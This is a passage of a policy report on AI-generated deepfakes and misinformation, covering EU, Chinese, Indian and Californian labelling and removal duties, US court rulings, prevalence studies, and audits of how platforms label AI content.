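Governments have also begun to ban "nudification" tools, which undress people in photographs. An EU ban under the AI Act, the bloc's main law on AI systems, applied from 2 December 2026. AI Forensics had complained in January that the Act regulated how companies prepare and mark a model's output but not the output itself, and that the Digital Services Act didn't cover Grok's website and app. A ban on the tool could close much of that gap because it applies even when no social media platform is involved.

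Vergnolle doubts that a new ban was the best remedy when the Commission had not yet enforced existing rules. I think the ban is still useful, because the older rules mainly cover large platforms and many nudification apps are run by small operators. But Vergnolle is right that a company willing to ignore the older rules may also ignore the ban, which is only days old.

Minnesota has passed its own ban, and xAI has sued to block it, arguing that it violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Masnick (2026), who edits the technology blog Techdirt and has no sympathy for Grok, thinks xAI has a good case because the law is far too broad. He argues that a narrow ban on AI-made child sexual abuse material might have survived, but this law isn't limited to images of minors.

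Masnick draws a comparison with an older Minnesota law against sharing private sexual images without consent. The state's supreme court upheld that law in 2020 under strict scrutiny, the test for laws that restrict speech because of its content. Such a law must serve a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means. The older law met this test because it defined the images precisely, applied only to people who shared them intentionally and without consent, and had seven exemptions, including for medical treatment, journalism and education.

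Those limits are hard to apply to a tool. A person who shares a former partner's photograph usually knows whether she agreed, while a generator's filter has only the file. A law against every edit that undresses a real person would also stop an adult from altering her own picture, but a law against only nonconsensual edits would require the company to establish consent, which its software can't detect. Requiring the person in the picture to verify their identity and agree would solve this, with some loss of privacy.

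### Images made with other companies' tools

The main limit of controls on a platform's own AI tools is that they cannot stop content made with other tools. A perfect filter on Grok would not have stopped the intimate deepfake among the four test posts, because its maker used a separate app. It also would not have stopped the flood video if that came from an outside generator. This limit applied on X even while Grok was in the news. In *Sexualized images on X*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Marsh says the problem "goes much further than Grok" and quotes a post on X that asked readers whether they had ever wanted to see a neighbour without clothes. X blocked the group's research into such material.

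The Grok case suggests that built-in filters can do more than move abusers elsewhere. Nudification apps had existed for years, yet Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos of real people, held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. The comparison with Grok's millions of images is loose, because videos on the forum were generally more explicit than a bikini picture. But it fits the view of CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, that earlier tools were never as easy to use or as widely distributed as Grok. Many of the people who typed a few words under a stranger's photograph would probably not have looked for a specialist app.

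A platform has to search its uploads to find AI-generated material made elsewhere. YouTube's likeness detection does this for faces. When YouTube opened it to members of its Partner Program in October 2025, creators enrolled by submitting an identity document and a short video of their face. YouTube then looked for their faces in other people's uploads and showed them possible matches. They could ask for a video's removal under YouTube's privacy rules. The detection doesn't depend on which generator made the video or whether the video carries any mark.

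Such a system could help the politician in the investment advert if the advert ran on YouTube and the politician had enrolled, though a face search won't find a cloned voice played over other pictures. The system helps the woman in the holiday photograph much less. She would have to give a scan of her face to every platform where a picture might appear, before anything had happened, and each platform would still find the picture only after someone posted it.

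## The case for legal duties, and the case against them

People who believe the investment advert lose money, and the woman shown in the intimate deepfake suffers. A platform that leaves this content up may get some bad press, but it keeps the views and, in the case of the advert, the fee. Supporters of legal duties think this is why voluntary policies fail, and that a company will spend enough on prevention only when it loses something by failing.

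Competition makes the problem worse, because a platform that stops recommending popular AI clips may lose viewers to a rival that still recommends them. A law binds both. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), made up of the EU's national platform regulators, warns that business models built to maximise engagement can lead platforms to make design choices that increase risk. Vergnolle and AI Forensics, both critical of X over Grok, also want legal duties enforced, and Čejková wants stronger ones.

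Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, argues from rights instead. In *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), she says Europeans have "a right to know whether what they see, hear or read" comes from AI. If they have that right, it shouldn't depend on which app they use.

Opponents of legal duties include American officials, many free-speech advocates and some of the companies. Mark Zuckerberg complained in January 2025 that Europe had ever more laws "institutionalizing censorship". X has fought legal duties in India, California and Minnesota, and the US Justice Department has backed its challenge to an EU fine. X and Meta have an obvious commercial interest in avoiding these duties, but Masnick, who has none, also objects to badly drafted laws.

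### Why a fine can make a platform delete too much

Supporters and opponents of legal duties are describing the same incentive. Suppose a platform loses *k* when it removes a lawful post and expects to lose *f* when it leaves up an unlawful one. If it cares only about money, it will remove a post when the probability that the post is unlawful is above *k* / (*k* + *f*).

If a lawful post earns a platform 10 cents and an unlawful one costs it a cent in bad publicity, the platform will remove only posts it thinks are at least 91% likely to be unlawful, so a lot of abuse stays up. If a law raises the expected cost of leaving up an unlawful post to $10, the threshold falls to about 1%, and the platform will delete even a post it thinks is 98% likely to be lawful.

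The numbers are invented, but the example shows why the design of a penalty matters. A fine for each missed post lowers the threshold, but a fine for lacking a working complaints system doesn't directly lower it, because the platform can't avoid that fine by deleting more posts. Lawmakers can also raise *k* by giving users a remedy when a platform wrongly removes their posts.

Opponents also worry that governments will use such laws to influence what people can say about the government. A duty to remove "false" content requires someone to decide what is false, and officials have a stake in that decision when the subject is a war or an election. Even an AI-generated video of a flood can matter politically if its caption blames the environment minister.

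### Whom the EU's labelling rules bind

Article 50 of the AI Act puts duties on two groups, providers and deployers. Providers develop an AI system, or have one developed, and offer it under their own name. Deployers use one under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. Providers of generators must mark their output in a machine-readable format so that software can identify it as AI-generated, according to the official wording in the European Commission's *Article 50*. Deployers who make a deepfake must tell viewers that it is artificial. They must also disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

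These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. Generators already on the market by then had until 2 December to start marking their output because of amendments published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The delay didn't cover visible labels on deepfakes, which deployers have had to add since August. Nobody has to label older deepfakes.

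Breaches of the EU AI Act's transparency obligations can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies. National authorities do most of the enforcement. But the European Commission's AI Office is responsible for AI systems built into very large platforms, according to the Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

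The most useful explanation of the rules is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, published on 20 July 2026. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but they address several problems that platforms have handled badly. Removing dust spots or reducing noise doesn't require a mark, while adding or removing an object does if it changes the picture's meaning. Eric Paré's light paintings would therefore need no mark, but a picture edited to put a weapon in somebody's hand would.

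Viewers must also be able to notice the disclosure without special tools, and a notice "hidden under layers of menu options" isn't enough. Advertisers can rely on a platform's labelling tool only if it produces a clear disclosure. So a company that runs a deepfake advert in Europe and relies on Meta's notice in the "About this ad" panel may well be breaking the law.

The guidelines treat satire more lightly. They don't count videos of mice arguing about cheese as deepfakes, because nobody would take them for real. A humorous fake of a real politician does count, but its maker can disclose the use of AI in a way that doesn't spoil the joke. The fake of the prime minister and the pigeon would therefore need a discreet notice at most.

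### What happens when a stranger posts a deepfake

A platform that only hosts other people's posts is neither a provider nor a deployer of the AI that made them. The guidelines "strongly" encourage platforms to preserve the marks in a file and help viewers detect AI content, but Article 50 doesn't require it. The result for the flood video depends on who made it:

- If a private individual made it for fun, the company behind the generator must mark the file. The individual owes no label, even when posting the video on social media.
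- If a content farm made it for money, the farm is a deployer and must label it visibly. This applies to a farm outside the EU too, if it foresees that people in the EU will see the video.
- If the user made it with the platform's own generator, the platform is the provider and must mark it.

In the first case, the platform can discard the mark when it compresses the video, show the video to a million people without a label, and still comply with Article 50. The duty on the content farm looks stronger, but the farm may be an anonymous operator on another continent, much harder to find than the platform that pays it.

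The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) imposes extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess the "systemic risks" that arise from the design or use of their services, both at least once a year and before they launch a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to children, elections and fundamental rights.

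Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks, with particular regard for freedom of expression. One possible measure it lists is to mark realistic fakes prominently and give users an easy way to declare them. This covers fakes made without AI, so it would apply to the Serbian protest footage as well as the flood video. Platforms must have their compliance audited and publish the results. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

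But marking is only one option on the list. A very large platform could decide that reach limits deal with the risk better, and the Commission would have to show that the platform's measures as a whole were inadequate before fining it for an unlabelled video. A smaller platform has no such duty, though it still has to process reports of illegal content. This duty helps the woman in the intimate deepfake more than anybody misled by the flood video, since a false video of a flood is usually lawful. An AI label does not affect whether a post is legal.

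This deliberate flexibility keeps the Commission from dictating a rule for each kind of post and lets platforms change their methods as generators improve. But it also makes it hard to know what counts as compliance. The European Board for Digital Services has published two yearly reports on risks and remedies. Both describe what platforms do, but neither identifies any of it as good practice. The second, from July 2026, acknowledges that some of these services had widely spread AI-generated sexual deepfakes, mostly of women and minors. The Commission's undecided case against X over Grok is the obvious test of whether the duties can be enforced.

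### The Code of Practice and who signed it

*The Indicator Guide to AI labels* calls the labelling laws a "grand bargain" (Mantzarlis, 2025). AI companies remain more or less free to offer general-purpose generators, and in return they have to invest in helping people recognise the output. The EU's Code of Practice, published on 10 June 2026, sets out what that investment should involve. Six independent experts drafted it with input from more than 180 organisations and other interested parties.

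The Code is voluntary and has separate sections for providers and deployers. Providers promise to mark what their systems generate, make the marks as hard to remove as they can, and offer a tool that lets people check a file. According to Munch (2026), in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, they also promise to test their methods before release and make them work across different systems. Deployers promise to put an icon or label where people will notice it under normal conditions.

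Signing the Code makes it easier for a company to show that it complies with the law, but doesn't exempt it from the law. The Commission will check signatories mainly against the Code's measures, and may treat their commitments as a mitigating factor when it sets a fine. A company that doesn't sign has to prove by other means that it complies, and can expect more questions.

The European Commission (2026) reports 266 signatories by 18 November 2026, with 103 signing the provider section and 219 the deployer section. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are among the providers. TikTok, Snap, X and xAI aren't on the list. They may still comply in another way, and TikTok already adds Content Credentials to the output of its own AI tool. xAI's absence is more worrying because of its record with Grok.

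The Code matters for generators because major companies have signed it, but it does little about hosting. Meta's signature covers images made with its own AI tools, but not how it handles images other people upload. The Code could therefore produce many well-marked files whose marks platforms fail to read, which is roughly what IPTC found in March. Euronews' *The EU is forcing tech companies to label deepfakes. Will it work?* (2026) reported similar warnings from experts that technical gaps and a lack of common standards could undermine enforcement.

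It is too early to say whether they were right, because the duty to mark output from older generators is only days old. Instagram began to require labels on realistic AI images on 2 December, the day the transition period ended. The law didn't oblige Meta to do this for users' posts, though the approaching legal duties may have encouraged it.

### China, India and California put the duty on platforms

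Three other governments have written rules for the platform itself.

| | China | India | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 September 2025 | 20 February 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Duty | Check uploads and add one of three labels | Collect and verify users' declarations, label AI content, and obey removal orders within three hours | Read provenance data, show it to users and avoid stripping it |
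| Trigger | An AI record in the file, a user's declaration or traces of AI | An upload, or for removal a court order or government notice | Provenance data in the file |
| Penalty | Whatever other Chinese laws provide | Loss of legal protection for users' posts | $5,000 per violation, counted daily |
| Evidence of compliance | Official counts of enforcement, but no labelling rate | Hard to check, because removal orders are generally not public | None yet |

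China's measures, translated in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), are the most detailed about labels. A platform first checks the file's metadata for a hidden label from the generator. If it finds one, it must tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If it finds none but the user declares AI use, the label says the content *may* be AI-generated. If there is neither, but the platform detects other signs of AI, the label says the content is *suspected* to be AI-generated.

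The platform must also write its name and a reference number into the metadata of labelled posts. This addresses the problem of a picture losing its record when it moves between services. Users must declare AI content, and nobody may maliciously delete or forge a label.

The three grades are a good idea. A classifier whose flags are right only 31% of the time shouldn't be used to label photographs "Made with AI", but the word "suspected" at least shows the doubt. It is unclear whether viewers notice the difference.

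Chinese companies seem to have responded quickly. By early September 2025, the video app Douyin, the social network Xiaohongshu and several AI developers had introduced watermarks, disclaimers or detection tools, according to Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025). China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that enforcement intensified in 2026. In September, authorities announced that a campaign against AI misuse had removed more than 5.61 million items and acted against over 49,000 accounts, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026).

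Those figures show that the authorities are active, but they don't measure what share of AI posts carries a label. The campaign also covered impersonation, violent or "vulgar" material and false information, so most of the removals may have been unrelated to missing labels. To measure compliance, somebody would have to run an audit like Indicator's on Douyin.

The campaign also illustrates what opponents of legal duties fear. The labelling measures require only information about how a post was made. But the regulator that enforces them, the Cyberspace Administration of China, also polices false information, in a country where the government's critics can't rely on independent courts. Hidden labels can help officials as well as viewers. Under the measures, an AI company can supply a file without a visible label if the user accepts responsibility for labelling it, but the company must keep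 logs that include details of the recipient for at least six months. Under the EU's guidelines, by contrast, companies shouldn't process information about the creator in order to mark a file.

India's rules, issued on 10 February 2026, require both labelling and fast removal. Large social media platforms must ask users whether an upload is synthetic, use reasonable technical measures to check the answer, and label the upload if it is synthetic. The rules also cut the deadline for obeying a court order or government notice about unlawful content from 36 hours to three. For complaints about intimate images, including faked ones, the limit is two hours.

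A platform that breaks the rules can lose its "safe harbour", which protects it from legal liability for what users post. This makes *f* in the earlier formula very large, and three hours leaves little time to check whether an order is justified. The two-hour limit for intimate images is easier to defend, because they do most of their damage early and a moderator can usually recognise them without investigating. But the three-hour limit also applies to political speech. X had already challenged the online portal through which Indian officials send removal notices, and the High Court of Karnataka rejected its case in September 2025.

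California's duty is much narrower. Under a law signed in October 2025, platforms with more than two million monthly users must check whether a file contains provenance data that follows a recognised standard, such as C2PA. They must tell users when that data shows that AI made or substantially altered the content, or that a camera captured it, and let users inspect the record. They also must not knowingly strip the data where keeping it is technically feasible.

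California's law would stop Instagram from reading a manifest and then discarding it, but it does not cover files that arrive without one. If the maker of the flood video had removed the manifest and lied about using AI, China's rules would require a "suspected" label if the platform detected signs of AI, and India's would require the platform to check the user's answer, while California's would require nothing. The Californian law is therefore easy to evade, but it is also hard to abuse because it never requires a platform or an official to judge what a post says.

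### What American courts have decided

American courts have tested the free-speech objection most directly. In 2012 the Supreme Court heard the case of a man who had lied about winning a medal, and held that speech doesn't lose First Amendment protection merely because it is false. To punish a lie, a government usually has to show some further harm, such as fraud. Courts would therefore probably strike down a general ban on posting about invented floods.

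California tried to regulate election deepfakes after the YouTuber Christopher Kohls posted a parody campaign advert with a clone of Kamala Harris's voice in July 2024 and Elon Musk shared it. In September the state passed one law that let people sue over deceptive election content and another that required large platforms to remove or label it.

John Mendez, a federal judge, blocked most of the first law within weeks and struck it down in August 2025. He accepted that deepfakes pose real risks, but found the law far too broad, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel". The law allowed parody only with a notice in text so large that it would have filled the screen in Kohls's video. His earlier ruling had left in place a milder rule that required a spoken disclosure in audio-only content, so he was objecting to the burden of the on-screen notice rather than to every duty to disclose.

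Mendez also struck down the law on platforms because it conflicted with Section 230, the federal statute that protects platforms from liability for most of what users post, not on First Amendment grounds. Congress can change Section 230 or make exceptions to it, but a state can't. In a third case, a federal appeals court refused in 2025 to block Minnesota's ban on election deepfakes, without settling the main question. It refused because Kohls's labelled parodies fell outside the ban and the other challenger had waited too long to ask for an urgent order.

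Courts may block even a duty to publish information. In 2024 another appeals court held that California probably couldn't make X report how it defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation, because this forced the company to take positions on controversial subjects. The state settled and kept the requirement that platforms file their terms of service. Those filings include TikTok's detailed account of how it checks uploads, so the remaining law has still been useful.

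These rulings threaten laws that order platforms to remove political fakes, but they threaten narrower duties much less. Minnesota's law against sharing private sexual images survived strict scrutiny in 2020, and Congress has since passed the Take It Down Act, which requires platforms to remove intimate images, including deepfakes, within 48 hours of a valid request. Britain goes further with a duty to match uploads against hashes of known intimate images. California's provenance duty also looks easier to defend than its election laws, because it requires a platform only to pass on a factual record already in the file. No court had ruled on the provenance duty by early December 2026.

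Supporters of legal duties can also point out that platforms suppress lawful speech without government involvement, as TikTok did with Full Fact's video. EU law gives affected users the right to a statement of reasons, an internal complaint and access to an outside dispute body. These rights give platforms more reason to avoid wrongful removals, which ought to matter most to opponents of regulation.

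Governments can pressure platforms even without a law. Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that Biden administration officials had repeatedly pressed Meta to take down posts about COVID-19, including satire. No statute required Meta to comply. Such pressure can be harder to challenge in court than a published law like the one Kohls defeated. When two states and several social media users sued over it, the Supreme Court dismissed the case in June 2024 because they couldn't show that the officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, were likely to cause them future harm.

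## How much harmful and false AI material spreads

People spread falsehoods on social media long before they could generate video. Those who used to put false captions on old photographs may have switched to AI, so a feed with many AI fakes isn't necessarily more misleading than an older one. Or AI may have made falsehoods easier to make, so that more people produce them and users see more of them.

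If AI has mostly changed how people make false content, platforms lose little by judging posts by their harm, and lawmakers should write duties that cover any fake. Labels and reach limits aimed only at AI would miss falsehoods made without it, and controls on built-in generators would send people back to older tools. If AI has made the problem larger, moderators who review one post at a time will fall behind. Platforms would then have more reason to cut off content farms' income, refuse requests at the generator, and use labels that software can apply in bulk. Leaving these measures to companies' goodwill would also be harder to justify.

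For intimate deepfakes, the Grok case makes the answer fairly clear. The dispute is mostly about false content such as the flood video.

### Where "one in four TikTok posts" comes from

The claim that about one in four TikTok posts is misleading is broader than the finding it comes from. That finding is in Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026), which a group of fact-checking organisations produced with a Spanish university.

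The researchers searched for posts from October 2025 in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain on five topics: the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics. They used about 100 search terms per language. Half were neutral, such as "migrants", and half often appear in misleading posts, such as "vaccine side effects" or "climate scam". From the 3.3 million posts collected, they drew 500 per platform and country, with each post's chance of selection proportional to its views. Fact-checkers then judged each sampled post.

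The 25% is therefore roughly the share of what people see on five contentious topics. Someone who uses TikTok mainly for football would presumably see a much smaller share. The published margin of error, about 2.5 points either way, accounts for the sample size and disagreements between fact-checkers, but not the choice of search terms.

The fact-checkers also recorded whether each misleading post contained AI-generated images or video. Multiplying the two shares gives a rough figure for material that is both misleading and AI-generated.

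| Platform | Misleading posts | AI-made share of misleading posts | Both misleading and AI-made |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 25% | 24% | 6% |
| YouTube | 12% | 19% | 2% |
| Facebook | 15% | 7% | 1% |
| X | 11% | 4% | 0.5% |
| Instagram | 8% | 3% | 0.2% |
| LinkedIn | 1% | None found | None found |

Most of the misleading material didn't depend on AI pictures, even on TikTok. The true share of AI-generated material is probably higher, because the fact-checkers didn't try to identify AI-written text.

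More than half of the AI-made falsehoods on TikTok and YouTube were about health. One YouTube channel posted only videos of "Dr. Isabela Navarro", an AI-generated woman in a white coat. In one video, she claimed that honey raises testosterone. The channel earned money from YouTube, and its videos had no AI label. Across all the platforms, only 16.5% of the misleading AI posts were visibly labelled by either the platform or the creator.

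### What users of X have flagged

X lets users write notes on misleading posts and shows a note publicly once enough people with differing views rate it helpful. Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, collected 82,076 posts that received such a note between January 2023 and January 2025. Using a language model to read the notes, they identified 6,024 of the posts, or 7.3%, as containing AI-generated content.

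*The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) used notes written up to January 2026 and found larger shares, with AI generating 16% of the misleading images and 13% of the misleading videos. The study counted only posts with pictures or video and included notes that never got enough support to appear, so the higher figures don't by themselves prove growth. But its monthly counts show a steady rise in AI-made posts, which was fastest for video and often followed the release of a new generator.

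Putting a false caption on genuine media was still by far the most common form of deception, accounting for 60% of the images and 76% of the videos. The Serbian protest passed off as a rally for Duterte is typical, except for the added chants.

### Searching for wars and floods in 2026

For *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues searched Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube from new accounts in late August 2026, using 15 terms such as "war", "flood" and "trump". They examined a random sample of 400 of the resulting posts and judged 43 of them (11%) to be deepfakes, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. They counted any realistic fake that a viewer could take for genuine as a deepfake, so some of the 43 may have done no harm. The posts they examined included invented war footage and many AI depictions of politicians.

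Fact-checkers' own records cover longer periods. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary et al., 2026) reports that confirmed or suspected AI content accounted for 24% of Full Fact's fact-checks between January 2025 and March 2026, compared with 8% a year earlier. In Europe, the share reported by EDMO fell from 16% in December 2025 to about 11% in May 2026, then rose to 15% in June. EDMO's *FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026) attributes the June increase mainly to a trend for AI-generated football fans, so online trends can affect the share as much as wars do.

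None of these counts gives a separate figure for a single war, disaster or election. Agência Brasil (2026) reports that Lupa, a Brazilian fact-checking agency, surveyed 1,294 fact-checks in at least ten languages and found that elections, wars and coups were the most common subjects of AI disinformation. The survey does not measure how much of the material on those subjects is fake.

It's also risky to infer from fact-checkers' percentages whether the total number of falsehoods is rising or falling. A newsroom can publish only a limited number of fact-checks a month, and it chooses claims that seem worth checking, so the number of articles might hardly change if twice as many falsehoods circulated. The AI share would rise if forgers merely switched from Photoshop to an AI generator, without people seeing any more falsehoods.

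### Why the estimates differ

Most of these percentages answer different questions.

| Source | What the researchers sampled | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Science Feedback | Misleading posts on five topics, weighted by views | 0% to 24%, depending on the platform |
| Drolsbach and colleagues | Misleading posts on X with a published note | 7% |
| Chrysidis and colleagues | Misleading images and videos on X with any note | 16% and 13% |
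| Rijsbosch and colleagues | All posts found with terms such as "war" | 11% (deepfakes only) |
| Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues | Full Fact's published fact-checks | 24% |

The share of deepfakes a study finds can depend heavily on its search terms. When Rijsbosch and colleagues searched for terms such as "deepfake" and "madewithai", the share rose from 11% to 32%. Sampling what people actually scroll past avoids this problem, but the results then depend on whose feeds are sampled. *Scrolling through ghosts* (Cui, 2026) reports that GPTZero, which sells AI detection, flagged 18% of the social media posts its tool had scanned since mid-July, and 42% of those on LinkedIn. *AI Content Is Everywhere on Social Media, Especially LinkedIn* (Spero, 2026) uses data from people who had installed a rival company's browser extension and agreed to share their results. People who install an AI detector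 are unlikely to have typical feeds, and both companies gain customers when the numbers are high. Most AI-written LinkedIn posts are also probably tedious rather than harmful.

The choice between counting posts and counting views can matter even more. Suppose a platform has 1,000 posts with a million views between them. Fifty of the posts (5%) are AI-made, and they get 200,000 of the views (20%). A researcher who picks posts at random will report that about 5% are AI-made, while one who picks them in proportion to their views will report about 20%. Both estimates are correct, and they differ because the average AI post gets 4,000 views and the average other post about 840.

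Now suppose that five of the AI posts get 150,000 of those 200,000 views. If the platform labels only the other 45, it can truthfully say that it labels 90% of AI posts, even though three quarters of AI post views go to unlabeled posts.

A few of the deepfakes that Rijsbosch and colleagues found account for most of the views: the median had 160,000 views, but the average was 8 million. On X, AI posts were 7.3% of the misleading posts that Drolsbach and colleagues studied, but they accounted for about 10% of the views because they got 40% more views on average.

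Views are the better measure of what people are exposed to. A minority of users may do most of the watching, so a 20% share of views doesn't mean that AI fills a fifth of everyone's feed.

Every study also depends on recognising AI content. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, asked 165 people to tell difficult AI pictures from real photographs, and they were right 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. Professionals do better, but Full Fact was certain that AI was involved in only 33 of its 112 cases. Rijsbosch and colleagues counted a post only if it showed clear signs of fakery, so they probably missed the best fakes. Five posts they hadn't identified as fake had an AI label from the platform. Human reviewers therefore tend to undercount, while automatic detectors can overcount because they sometimes flag real content as AI.

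### Do false AI posts spread further?

Misleading AI posts seem to spread further on X than other misleading posts. Drolsbach and colleagues found that they got 40% more views, 48% more likes and 17% more reposts. AI posts are more likely to include a picture or video and to be about entertainment, which could explain some of the difference. After the researchers adjusted for such factors, and for the size and age of the account, the gaps fell to 12% for views and 19% for likes, but only to 16% for reposts.

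Chrysidis and colleagues looked at the most popular 1% of flagged posts each month. AI-made images were 1.56 times as common in this group as among all flagged images, and AI-made videos were 1.25 times as common as among all flagged videos. This implies that roughly a quarter of the most popular flagged images were AI-made, compared with 16% of all flagged images. Users responded to the AI-made posts mostly with likes, whereas miscaptioned photographs drew relatively more replies and reposts.

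Both analyses use the same note system, so they don't independently confirm each other. Users can only write notes about posts they see. If they miss obscure AI fakes more often than obscure false captions, the data will overstate how popular AI posts are. The median time to a first note was 11.3 hours for AI videos and 9.1 hours for miscaptioned ones, which is weak evidence of this. The longer delay also gave the AI videos more time to spread before anyone challenged them.

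The advantage is small compared with the one held by accounts that repeatedly post falsehoods. Science Feedback found that on X, these accounts got about ten times as many interactions per post for each follower as credible sources did. The two comparisons aren't equivalent, but they suggest that a platform worried about the spread of falsehoods should look at who is posting before which tool they used.

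### Were the fears overblown?

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier made the best-known sceptical case in *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023). They argued that a larger supply of falsehoods wouldn't greatly increase consumption, because falsehoods were already plentiful and only a minority of people consumed many of them. They also thought more realistic fakes would make little difference, since crude ones already worked. Finally, they expected tailoring messages to individuals to do less than people feared, because it is hard to change minds. The first two claims are forecasts that we can now partly check.

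The supply of AI material has grown. *Measured from the feed* (2026) estimates that the video generators with available figures produce about 6.2 billion videos a year, more than half of them from Grok. Many of these never reach a feed. Even if people posted all of them to TikTok, these videos would make up only about 4% of the roughly 140 billion uploaded there each year.

It is harder to say whether consumption grew. Science Feedback first measured the share of misleading content in spring 2025 and did so again that October. The share rose from about 20% to 25% on TikTok and from 8.5% to 12% on YouTube, and was broadly stable on Facebook, X and Instagram. TikTok and YouTube also have the most AI-made falsehoods, which is some evidence against the sceptics' view.

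But AI probably doesn't explain the whole increase. Without the identified AI posts, the misleading share of the October sample would be about 20% on TikTok and 10% on YouTube. AI could account for all of TikTok's rise only if TikTok had almost no AI falsehoods in the spring, which is unlikely. Even if the same were true of YouTube, AI would explain only part of its rise. Two measurements are also too few to separate a trend from a bad month, and nobody recorded the AI share in the first.

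The sceptics' claim about realism has held up better. Real footage with a false caption was still the most common kind of visual falsehood on X at the start of 2026. The language model Drolsbach and colleagues used rated 77% of misleading AI posts as hard to believe, compared with 62% of other misleading posts, though those posts predate the latest video generators. In the British study, 66 of the 112 AI cases had little or no potential to cause specific harm, 24 of them because too few people believed the claim.

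The other 46 could have contributed to real harm, such as unrest, fraud or bad medical decisions. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues consider the risk serious and growing. They draw on research in which certain falsehoods matter in certain circumstances, which fits the evidence better than treating all falsehoods as dangerous or dismissing them all. A fake flood video that does nothing on an ordinary day may do a lot of damage during an evacuation, but that damage would barely change an average over millions of posts.

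If every identified AI fake disappeared from TikTok, 20% of views on these topics would still go to misleading posts. That is probably the most useful number for the five views, because no rule that applies only to AI would affect those posts. The case for cutting off income is stronger, but it doesn't depend much on AI either. On YouTube, 103 channels that repeatedly posted falsehoods were large enough to qualify for advertising money, and 83 of them appeared to be receiving it.

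## Whether platforms label what they promise to label

Labels and penalties for undisclosed AI content depend on a platform detecting that a post is AI-made. Researchers can test this with a labelling audit, uploading images and videos they know to be AI-made without using the disclosure setting, then counting how many get a label. Audit results improved between October 2025 and September 2026, but platforms still do much worse on deepfakes circulating in people's feeds than on files uploaded by auditors.

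### One Sora video on eight platforms

In October 2025, reporters made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video app, and confirmed that the file's Content Credentials identified it as AI-generated. They posted it to eight platforms using the default settings. Only YouTube added a notice, according to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). The notice read "Altered or synthetic content", didn't mention AI, and appeared only to viewers who opened the description. All eight platforms stripped the credentials.

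One video is too few to estimate a labelling rate, but the failures are informative because a file with an intact signed record from a major AI company is among the easiest kinds of AI content to label.

It's less clear how many platforms broke a promise. TikTok and LinkedIn had said in 2024 that they would use Content Credentials to label AI video. Meta and Pinterest had promised to use them only for images, and The Washington Post found no sign that Snapchat was connected with the standard.

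### Indicator's two audits

The first large audit appeared the same month. Over three weeks, Indicator published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best with images, but labelled only 55%. TikTok labelled no AI videos except those made with its own in-app tool.

Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators. This is hard to excuse, since each company decides both how to mark its files and which marks its platform checks for. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok didn't dispute the findings and said labelling was a work in progress.

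For its second audit, in March 2026, Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of what Indicator posted, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October, which may be partly because Google had begun to attach Content Credentials more consistently.

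The results varied with the generator, the platform and the device used for the upload. IPTC found that LinkedIn missed Meta's files and Pinterest missed Google's, though each platform could handle files from the other two generators. On LinkedIn, an OpenAI image was almost certain to get a label and a Meta image was almost certain not to, so the 67% figure isn't the chance that any given AI image there would be labeled.

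### Where the mark gets lost

Some AI-generated files never had a mark. When The Washington Post ran its test, Sora's developer version added neither a visible watermark nor Content Credentials. Meta's generator marked its images in March 2026, but in ordinary photo metadata, which LinkedIn doesn't check.

Other files lose their mark on the way to the platform. Mantzarlis found that just saving an AI video on a laptop before uploading it elsewhere stripped the metadata. Cropping also defeated the labels. So people can remove a mark without meaning to deceive anyone. Metadata loss may also partly explain why the upload device mattered in Indicator's audit.

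A platform can also read the mark without showing users a label. Andy Parsons of Adobe told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. An auditor can't distinguish this from a failure to check for the mark, but it should be much easier to fix because the platform only has to display information it already has.

### What 15 out of 105 shows

Instagram's 15 labels out of 105 images come to 14.3%. If Indicator made another 105 images and uploaded them in the same way, chance alone would probably give a slightly different figure. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, estimates how far the underlying rate could plausibly be from the observed one:

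(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is 15/105, *n* is 105, and *z* is 1.96, which gives a 95% interval of about 9% to 22%. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the gap between Instagram and TikTok, which labelled about a third, and an even poorer one for the gap between Instagram and LinkedIn.

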